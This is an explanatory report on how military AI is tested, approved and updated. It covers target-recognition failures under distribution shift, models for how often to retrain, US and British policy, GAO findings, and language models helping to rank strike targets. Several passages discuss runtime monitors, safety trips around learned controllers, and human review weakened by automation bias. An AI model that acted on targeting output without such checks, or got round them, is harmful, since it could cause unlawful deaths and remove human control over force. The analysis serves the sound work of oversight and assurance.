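In 2021, a US Air Force general described an experimental target-recognition program that performed badly when its input changed. It had worked well with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident in its answers, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The general blamed the training data. Better data can be hard to get because Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to photograph than the pedestrians a self-driving car must recognise.

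Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in satellite, drone and radar data, has shown a similar weakness. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate drops elsewhere. These figures are old, and Maven has kept developing since. They also don't include the analysts' accuracy in bad weather, which presumably fell too.

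In a controlled experiment funded by DARPA and the US Army, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025, *Multiple Distribution Shift*) trained six copies of the same object detector on simulated drone images of a city. They trained one copy on clear images and the other five on images with one dominant weather effect, such as snow or fog. They then tested all six on three sets of images with mixed weather. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of objects found). A perfect score is 1.

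| Training weather | Same weather as in training | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Falling leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Neither detector had trained on these mixtures, but the clear-weather detector lost between 40% and 78% of its score, while the snow detector lost between 21% and 56%. Training on difficult images before approval therefore reduces the need for later updates but doesn't remove it.

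Ngu and colleagues also added rules that discard suspicious detections, such as a pedestrian who overlaps a vehicle. On the first mixed set, the rules raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 0.35 to 0.62, while recall fell from 0.27 to 0.25. Such rules can reduce false alarms without retraining, but they cannot recover objects the detector missed, which were still three-quarters of the total.

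A fall in a model's score can exaggerate how much the model has deteriorated. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) examines classifiers that match sensor readings to one of 95 locations, after nearly three years underground. For one set of inputs, median precision appeared to fall by 47 points, from 0.656 to 0.187. Of those points, 23.5 came from 53 locations that no longer appeared in the data, for which the scoring method gave the classifier zero. Counting answers one location away as correct removed another 21.4 points, though random guessing would have produced about half of that gain. Engineers should do this analysis before they retrain a model, because part of the fall may come from the test.

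An update process has to cover maps and databases too, because retraining a vision network would not correct an old entry in a target database. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Iran war, an American cruise missile hit a school in Minab, Iran. UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at at least 168. The school had once stood inside a naval compound, but a wall separated the two by 2016. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The Pentagon had not yet told members of Congress whether Maven played a part.

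### How fast conditions change in Ukraine

In 2022, new battlefield technology in Ukraine lasted about seven months before it was replaced, according to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025). That fell to five or six months in 2023, three or four months in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. The article does not explain how these periods were measured.

Other accounts give different figures. In Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023), a British air commodore says developers have eight weeks between versions 1.1 and 1.2 of a product. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) counts eight phases of drone development in four years, or one every six months. The figures probably measure different things. A team can change a drone's radio frequencies in days or weeks, while a new type of drone takes longer to spread.

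Predictable behaviour can become a weakness. When jammed, some Russian drones turn back towards the last place they had a stable signal. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* reports that one Ukrainian unit says it switches its jammer on and off to keep such a drone in one place until it runs out of fuel. Turning back is a sensible fallback and would probably pass any test against a jammer that stays on, but it fails against an enemy who has seen the drones do it.

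Retraining cannot keep up with some changes. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable instead of using a radio link, so a jammer has no signal to disrupt, however good its software. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Jamming still matters for long-range drones that rely on satellite navigation. According to Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, Russia was expected to start fitting these with 20-element anti-jam antennas in September 2026.

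A product's performance in the field can therefore decline even if the product doesn't change. A former Ukrainian officer who now helps the government buy drones told Defense One (2025) that the performance of most American drones in Ukraine had declined over the previous year. This is one buyer's judgement, but it fits this pattern.

Approval can take longer than these cycles. The head of Dignitas Ukraine, a non-profit organisation that supplies technology to the army, told The Strategist that its mobile drone-repair workshop took nine months to certify, even though her organisation had written the certification criteria. At the pace of early 2025, battlefield technology would go through six to ten generations in that time. The case shows only how slow the paperwork can be, since a workshop is not an AI system.

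Ukraine has made it easier for developers to obtain recent data. In January 2026 it launched Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform where companies train and test military AI. By June, more than 100 companies were using it (Ukrainska Pravda, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom*, 2026). The data include ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). In March the defence minister also offered millions of drone videos to Ukrainian companies and allied countries (Steckler and Winter-Levy, *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, 2026).

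CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that developers need a constant supply of recent data because target-recognition models lose accuracy as enemies improve their evasion. It also reports that recognition range in combat has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre. Yet the director of one Ukrainian drone company told Military Times, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the targets are still camouflaged. Recent data allows faster retraining, but someone still has to check that each new version is better than the last.

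### Noticing that a model has aged

Engineers cannot rely on a model's confidence to detect its decline, because a model can be confident and wrong, as the Air Force's program was. They can instead compare incoming images with the training images and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge such detectors on speed as well as accuracy. If a detector needs 600 images and a drone takes one per second, the alarm will come only after 10 minutes of flight.

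A difference between images also doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. Autumn leaves may change every image without hiding any tanks. Accuracy can also fall when the images barely change, since a new camouflage net may hide a tank by altering only a few pixels. To measure accuracy directly, people have to check the model's answers. If a vehicle detector's miss rate doubled from 5% to 10%, they would need to check about 170 vehicles to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They would also have to find those vehicles without the detector, since its output leaves out the ones it missed.

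### Ways to approve the next version

Once engineers know that a model has aged, they and the authority have several options, which differ mainly in how much of the old evidence they can keep:

| Option | Evidence that carries forward | New work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep the model frozen** | All of it, while the operating conditions hold | Checking that they still hold | The conditions may have changed for good |
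| **Retrain and approve again** | The requirements, the development process and tests of unchanged parts | Testing the new model and the whole system, then a new approval | It may take longer than the enemy's next change |
| **Agree a change plan in advance** | The authority's approval of the permitted changes, test methods and pass marks | Running the agreed tests on each version | It covers only changes that somebody foresaw |
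| **Isolate the learned part** | Proofs and tests of everything outside it | Showing that the new model meets the same requirements at its boundary | Engineers may be unable to specify those requirements |

When conditions change, the authority can keep a model frozen and restrict where it is used. If a detector fails in snow, the authority can forbid its use in snow, and the evidence for its performance in other weather remains valid. This approach suits civil aviation, where an operator can usually wait for better weather, more than it suits an army, whose enemy may choose to attack in snow.

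Retraining followed by full approval gives the authority the most control over each version, but it has to rely mainly on fresh tests.

The best-developed change plans come from medicine. In December 2022 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled medical devices two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan generally needs one.

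A similar plan for a military vehicle detector might allow engineers to retrain it on new images of the same vehicles from the same camera. Each new version would have to find at least 95% of vehicles in a test set that the developers never see, and its detection rate could be no more than two percentage points below the previous version's in any type of terrain. Operators would keep the previous version ready to restore. The plan would not allow engineers to add new kinds of target or connect the detector to a weapon.

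Medical scanners do not face patients who are trying to defeat them. In war, a test set that was realistic when the authority approved the plan may be out of date six months later, so independent testers would need permission to refresh it. Repeated attempts are another problem. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and developers submit 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is

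1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images for each one.

Isolating a learned component from the rest of the system reduces the work needed to approve an update. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes that engineers need not recheck the whole system after updating a learned component if the new version meets the same contract. For a camera that helps a drone land, the contract might be that in daylight and below 100 metres, its position estimate is within one metre 99.9% of the time. Engineers would test the new network against this contract without redoing the proofs about the flight controls. The X-62A flights were broadly similar, since the team could keep changing the AI while the safety trips stayed the same.

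Two versions of a network can meet the same contract but differ in how their errors cluster. The old network's errors might be scattered at random, so the drone corrects each one with the next image. The new network might make just as few errors, but all in a row over wet concrete. A contract for a learned component therefore has to limit how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

### How often to update

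Suppose a model's error rate grows by d percentage points a week after each update, and every update returns it to its starting level. If engineers update every T weeks, the extra error rises from zero to dT and averages dT/2. Updates can also do harm, which we can measure in point-weeks. One point-week is one extra percentage point of error for one week. If each update causes an expected harm of c point-weeks, the average loss is

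L = dT/2 + c/T.

Waiting longer increases the first term and reduces the second. The loss is smallest when the derivative d/2 − c/T² is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/d).

In this invented example, the error rate grows by one point a week and 3% of updates are bad. On a reconnaissance drone, a bad update adds 30 points of error for a week before operators restore the old version. The expected harm per update, c, is 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 point-weeks, and the best interval between updates is about 1.3 weeks. If the same model guides a weapon, its owners might judge a bad update to be 100 times as harmful. Then c is 90 and the best interval is about 13 weeks, which is only ten times as long because the interval grows with the square root of c.

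The interval between updates does not need to be exact. Waiting twice as long as the best interval raises the average loss by only 25%, but waiting nine months raises the reconnaissance drone's loss from 1.3 points to 19.5.

The calculation so far applies only if engineers can release a model as soon as they have trained it. If testing and approval take D weeks, every model is already D weeks old when it reaches the field, which adds dD to the loss. Releasing versions more often does not reduce this delay.

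Longer testing may still be worthwhile if it catches bad updates. Suppose each extra week of testing halves c. With the best interval for each value of c, the average loss is:

| Extra weeks of testing | Reconnaissance drone | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 points | 13.4 points |
| 1 | 1.9 points | 10.5 points |
| 2 | 2.7 points | 8.7 points |
| 4 | 4.3 points | 7.4 points |
| 8 | 8.1 points | 8.8 points |

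The reconnaissance drone does best with no extra testing, while the weapon does best with about four weeks. This supports basing the length of a review on the harm a bad update could do, as MIL-STD-882E does for the depth of analysis, rather than using one approval timetable for all military AI.

The model leaves out a lot. Error rarely grows steadily, and a new camouflage net might add 40 points overnight. In that case, engineers should update when they notice the change, not on a fixed date. Retraining may not restore the original accuracy, and it may damage capabilities that the system's users will need again. A long gap between updates may also make each update larger and riskier, so c could depend on T. The hardest assumption to defend is that a missed tank and a dead civilian can be measured on the same scale. Commanders may reasonably refuse to trade one against the other and instead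 set a maximum risk for each update.

### Proposals for continuous assurance

Continuous assurance means keeping a system's safety argument up to date for as long as it is in use. At present this is mostly slow manual work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found it costly and prone to error. The same research found that engineers tend to overestimate how much a change affects, which leads to unnecessary rechecking.

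Their proposed framework starts with an assurance case in which every claim has links to its evidence. It then works like this:

1. While the system operates, monitors check the assumptions behind the claims, such as how accurate a sensor is. Other monitors track a confidence score for each claim.
2. If an assumption fails, or a score drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the framework reopens the claim.
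3. After an update or a persistent alert, engineers collect the changes, the monitors' records and any incident reports. They sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.
4. For each invalid or uncertain claim, they choose a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. They start with claims that matter most for safety or have cheap evidence.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that engineers use before deployment. As an example, they modelled a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation rises and stops when radiation becomes critical. They proved that its safety controller cannot get stuck and always responds to the same events in the same way. They also wrote a program that reruns one of their two verification tools whenever an engineer saves a changed property, then rewrites the matching part of the assurance case. Engineers still have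 to link the other tool's results by hand.

The monitoring and updating stages remain future work, and the robot has no learned component. The program shows that software can keep an argument consistent with its proofs. It is harder to decide which claims retraining a network has invalidated. Retraining may change every weight, so a cautious engineer would probably mark every claim about the network as uncertain and keep only the claims about other parts. Continuous assurance would then save little work unless the designers had already isolated the network.

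*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* would make that isolation part of the process. It recommends that engineers keep numbered versions of each component's contract alongside the model and its training data, and that components report "unknown" when the contract's assumptions fail. The paper is a research agenda rather than a tested method, and it lists certification over a system's lifetime as an unsolved problem.

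An armed force that adopted such a scheme would have to decide what operators may do while a claim is open. If a fleet had to land whenever its confidence score fell from 0.96 to 0.94, an enemy could ground it by confusing the monitors, but if it could keep flying, reopening the claim would protect nobody until engineers finished their work. The force could instead withdraw only the tasks that depend on the doubtful claim, so that a drone whose vehicle detector is in question could still carry supplies.

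## What armed forces require and what they field

Each armed force has its own rules on how much testing a weapon's AI needs before use and after an update. In the United States, the main rules for weapons that can choose their own targets are in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which binds the whole Department of Defense.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile sent after a particular formation of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous. A missile that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

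Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, says that about 40 armed forces have used such weapons since the early 1980s (Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*). His example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself when there are too many for its operator. Most of these weapons run on conventional, deterministic software, so their long service is little evidence of how reliable learned components are.

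### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate" further. A person does not have to approve every shot. A commander who chooses the area, time and type of target before launch may have exercised enough judgement. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

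The testing rules require a weapon to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses feasible countermeasures. It must also complete each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. A conventional monitor can enforce such limits, much as the safety trips do on the X-62A.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for programmes to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also has no specific protocols for testing AI, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out. It requires programmes to follow MIL-STD-882E, but, as with the bystander network, that standard's analyses reveal little about what a neural network will fail to recognise.

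Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exemption is for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by shooting at objects, not people, though these weapons must still pass the tests. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably be exempt, although Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

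A weapon modified after approval needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Smaller changes still require enough testing to show that they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must also look for new operating states, and must test each one if the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation tells them to.

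The rule about operating states suits conventional software better than neural networks. Suppose a drone has four states: search, track, attack and return. If a programmer adds a fifth, the change is easy to find. But retraining the vision network could make the drone start tracking buses without changing its states or the permitted moves between them. Testers would have to catch this under the more general rule on safety features, which does not specify how many test images are enough.

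The directive also requires tests before fielding to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement suits a frozen model that engineers retrain and retest. A weapon that learned during a mission would be much harder to reconcile with the rules, because nobody could test each change before the weapon acted on it. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it has no separate procedure for approving them.

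The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's section on testing, so a weapon that is urgently needed would still have to go through the tests.

### The overdue revision

In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". He cited growing capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran (Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026)). He also expected the policy to distinguish between levels of risk and to change more often. Senator Joni Ernst was concerned that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the policy was not designed for.

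On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No revised directive appears to have become public since, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. It was the latest version in March, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

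A main question for the revision is whether the directive should cover targeting software. The directive applies only to weapons, so a program that recommends targets to an officer may fall outside it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending them to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside one munition or directs many.

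The proposal would close a gap, since a program that commands a hundred drones matters at least as much as the software in each one. It would still leave out a program that needs a person to approve each recommendation, even if the person approves nearly all of them within seconds.

### Guidance on testing, and the British rules

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives government test teams non-binding advice. It treats AI built from human-written rules as ordinary software and concentrates on machine learning, for which it says comprehensive testing is often no longer feasible. Besides the familiar problems of opaque models and sensitivity to small input changes, it notes that developers change these systems often. These problems make it hard to generalise from a set of tests to the system's behaviour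 in use.

The guidebook advises testers to join a project early, help write testable requirements, and help work out how units will use the system. It also recommends formal methods alongside physical tests. This is sensible, but formal methods help least with tasks such as recognising a combatant, because nobody can formally state the property to be proved.

The first edition leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101*, also excludes generative AI, so a team testing a language model gets little specific help from either document.

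The Pentagon has been stricter about code that language models write. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Developers must record which models and versions they used, and must review and test the code much as they would hand-written code. A person must approve any change to safety-critical functions.

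Britain's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part, a directive that the ministry's organisations must follow, applies to AI across defence, not only in weapons. It makes senior officers in each major part of the ministry responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI. It also implements the principles of a 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, one of which is that AI systems must be demonstrably reliable. Under that principle, the ministry must keep reviewing and testing a system's performance, particularly if the system learns over time or moves to a new setting. British policy addresses adaptive systems more explicitly than Directive 3000.09 does, but neither sets a numerical standard for them.

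| Document | Binding? | Does it cover language models? |
|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09** | Yes | Only as part of a weapon system |
| **DoD Manual 5000.101** | Yes | No |
| **Pentagon test guidebook** | No | Leaves their testing to later editions |
| **Pentagon software instruction** | Yes | Yes, when they write code |
| **JSP 936, Part 1** | Yes, in Britain | Yes, under its general rules for AI |

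### The move towards speed

In January 2026 the Pentagon released an AI strategy that makes fast adoption the priority. It requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy publication.

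This power looks broader than the waiver in Directive 3000.09. The directive is department policy, not statute, so the board seems able to waive its testing rules. The board could not waive the federal law that requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full-rate production, but that law would not normally apply to a language model that the department buys as a service.

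The June memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". According to War on the Rocks, the memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI and orders standard testing methods, but does not assign the assurance work to any office or direct funding to it.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about half the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that would usually check such systems independently. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Directive 3000.09, which is still binding, relies on this office to decide when a change to a weapon needs more testing.

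In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that defend against drones (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). He reissued a corrected version in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Officials must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. They can give interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk, and they must explain any refusal in writing. A service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change has created a new risk.

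The last of these rules addresses Courtney's complaint about services repeating each other's work. Reusing the evidence is reasonable if the software and the conditions are the same. For a learned component, it will be hard to decide whether retraining, or a move from desert to snow, is a material change.

Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It is meant to address an acquisition system that lags behind technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). At the start of December, the command was still mostly a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon expected to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind.

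Military doctrine is moving in the same direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting guide that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). At present, according to the guide, a human initiates them. The description does not authorise any system. Under the 2023 directive, an attack weapon that worked this way would need senior review.

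### What the GAO found in ten projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of military AI projects on 14 October 2026. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different project. The projects included tools to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

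The GAO compared the projects with six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that the memo is not a department instruction, though the Pentagon has signalled that programmes should follow it. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to do so. The officials' other answers included these:

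| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Project requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

Safety engineering starts by listing hazards, so it is not necessarily a bad sign that six teams have identified risks. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because without monitoring operators may not notice that a frozen model has become outdated. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still add it.

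The sample is also small. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and even if the GAO had chosen its ten at random, three uncertain answers would be compatible with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. The survey is good evidence that some projects do not follow the guidelines closely, but it cannot show how common this is. It also cannot show whether the systems are unreliable, because the GAO recorded what officials said about their process, not how often the systems failed.

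The finding on staff is firmer because it doesn't depend on a sample. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three were in place by February 2026, and the GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the other seven positions. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and clarify the duties of the office that oversees AI policy. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

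### Language models in targeting

Large language models that help choose targets are the clearest current example of a capable system without certification-grade evidence. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to War on the Rocks. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved Maven from an experiment to a formal programme of record.

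NDTV reports that a Pentagon official told Bloomberg the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If so, the model only makes recommendations, and its mistakes do harm only when people accept them. How well this protects against mistakes depends on how much time and information each person has to check the recommendations.

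A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If each took ten minutes to check, the work would require about seven analysts on duty at all times. A large headquarters could easily staff that, so the pace alone does not show that people were approving targets blindly. But intelligence officials have also set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would require 167 analysts on duty at all times if each decision took ten minutes.

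Reviewers may also trust the model too much, a tendency called automation bias. If a model proposes N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, the number of wrong targets they approve is

N × e × (1 − c).

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets, 5% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. They approve five wrong targets. A better model gets only 2% wrong, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch only 70% of its errors, so they approve six. Testing the model alone would show a large improvement, although the results had become slightly worse. Testers therefore have to measure the model and its users together.

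According to Schneider, Horowitz similarly sees the greater risk in generals who trust their dashboards too much. Language models may make this worse, because they can generate invented facts, complete with precise coordinates, as fluently as true ones.

Public measurements provide little evidence of how reliable these models are at targeting. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and invented answers about non-existent things up to 94% of the time. HalluLens came out in spring 2025, so the models it tested are now several generations old. Those models also had to answer from memory, whereas Maven can supply a model with intelligence reports and sensor data. A newer model with good data might do much better, but a general-knowledge benchmark could not show that it identifies military targets reliably.

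The older figures for Maven itself, from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, show that it was much worse than human analysts at identifying objects. They predate the war with Iran, and identifying objects is a different task from ranking targets. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap has since closed. There is no public evidence that Claude chose targets badly in Iran, or that it chose them well enough to meet a stated standard.

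### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted its contract to assure that the armed forces would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and sought to label it a supply chain risk (Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Anthropic sued. C4ISRNET reports that an appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. By October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

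Much of the dispute is about who should decide how the state uses force, which testing cannot settle. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said that a private company should not set the rules, though she thought Congress should provide limits. The dispute also concerns reliability, because a developer may know about weaknesses that its customer has not found. A limit on use can therefore serve as a safety warning, and a customer that rejects the limit needs its own evidence that the model is fit for the purpose.

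The Pentagon has little capacity to produce such evidence. It often relies on benchmarks that vendors supply, War on the Rocks reports. In May 2026 it increased the number of companies authorised to provide frontier models on its most classified networks from one to eight, but did not expand its evaluation staff to match. The June memorandum also directs officials, where the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies (Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*). This gives vendors a reason not to disclose which uses their models are unsuitable for.

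Having eight suppliers helps reliability because the Pentagon can replace a model that turns out to be faulty. But agreement between two models would be weak evidence that a target is correct, because they may make the same mistakes.

### What to do about unproven models

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that military AI is a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The strongest version of this argument is that people die while systems are being tested. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS. An uncrewed aircraft would not have needed a rescue. A base without a drone defence may lose soldiers every week that an approval is late.

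Suppose a new defence would save s lives a week, after subtracting any deaths it causes. Testing it for another w weeks would fix a fault and save i more lives a week over n weeks of service. Waiting saves more lives only if

n × i > w × s.

If the defence would save two lives a week, delaying it 10 weeks for tests would mean 20 more deaths. If the fault would kill one person every 10 weeks, fixing it would save 10 lives over 100 weeks of service, so the base should use the defence now. But if the base already has a good defence and the new one would save only one extra life every two weeks, the delay would mean five more deaths, and the base should wait for the tests.

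The evidence for speed is therefore strongest where soldiers face an immediate threat and have no good alternative. It is weaker for targeting software, because analysts were already choosing targets and nobody has published how much a language model improves the results. More strikes a day means more output, but some of those strikes may hit the wrong target.

CSIS adds that indefinite caution carries risks of its own, because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. The warning is fair, but CSIS's evidence is mixed. It describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, but also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy. Its recommendation is more cautious than the warning might suggest, since it wants US forces to experiment during training and exercises and systematically evaluate how the systems fail.

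Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies robotics at George Mason University, takes the opposite position and wants to keep generative AI out of weapon control. A lasting reason for this view is that nobody can specify correct target identification precisely, test enough cases to rule out rare errors, or build a simple monitor that recognises a wrong answer. All three problems could remain even if models improved greatly. High error rates on old benchmarks are weaker support, since newer models may have lower ones.

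This is a strong case against letting a language model release weapons by itself, but it is less clear how far the prohibition should extend. A model that fires a missile plainly controls a weapon, unlike one that summarises maintenance records. A model that ranks targets is in between. Officers are in control if they check each target against other sources, but the model effectively is if they approve the list as it arrives. A prohibition would need to set conditions for the human check, or units could comply by adding a person who approves targets without checking them.

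The defence analyst Vincent Carchidi would direct more research towards hybrid systems, which combine learned components with explicit rules and can offer guarantees. For example, a language model might propose targets while conventional software compares each one with a list of protected sites. Engineers could prove that every target x that passes the check satisfies

|x − s| ≥ 500 metres for every site s on the list,

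whatever the model proposes. The Department of Defense's advice to use formal methods alongside testing fits this approach, and the flights of the X-62A show that conventional limits can contain a learned controller.

But the guarantee depends on the list. If the list had left out the school in Minab, as the outdated intelligence reportedly did, the proof would have held and the missile would still have hit the school. Hybrid systems are worth researching because they can rule out whole classes of error. So far, though, most of the evidence for them comes from tasks with measurable limits, and no hybrid has solved the problem of identifying a lawful target.

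War on the Rocks accepts that the Pentagon was right to remove many old barriers, but argues that the department must now expand its capacity to evaluate AI as it uses more of it. Operators stop using systems they do not trust, so weak testing can slow adoption as well as cause accidents. The department also missed its July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, despite having the power to waive many rules. Other causes of delay remain, including security approval, which can take 12 to 18 months for a single system, and clearances, for which a new engineer may wait most of a year.

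This position has the most direct evidence of the four. The GAO's staffing figures, which come from a separate investigation, also support it. The evidence that there are too few evaluators is stronger than the evidence that adding more would be enough.

A 30-day deadline leaves time for useful tests. If a model made no errors on 3,000 independent targets, the zero-failure bound would show with 95% confidence that it is wrong less than once in 1,000. Checking the targets at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, or about a month for three analysts. The analysts would need realistic cases with known answers, which are hard to obtain. Even a model that was wrong once in 1,000 would propose about one wrong target a day at the pace of the first day in Iran.

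To support a claim of one error in 100,000, the analysts would need 300,000 cases and 50,000 hours, which is a month's work for about 300 people. Frontier models change every few months, and the analysts would have to repeat most of that work for each new version.
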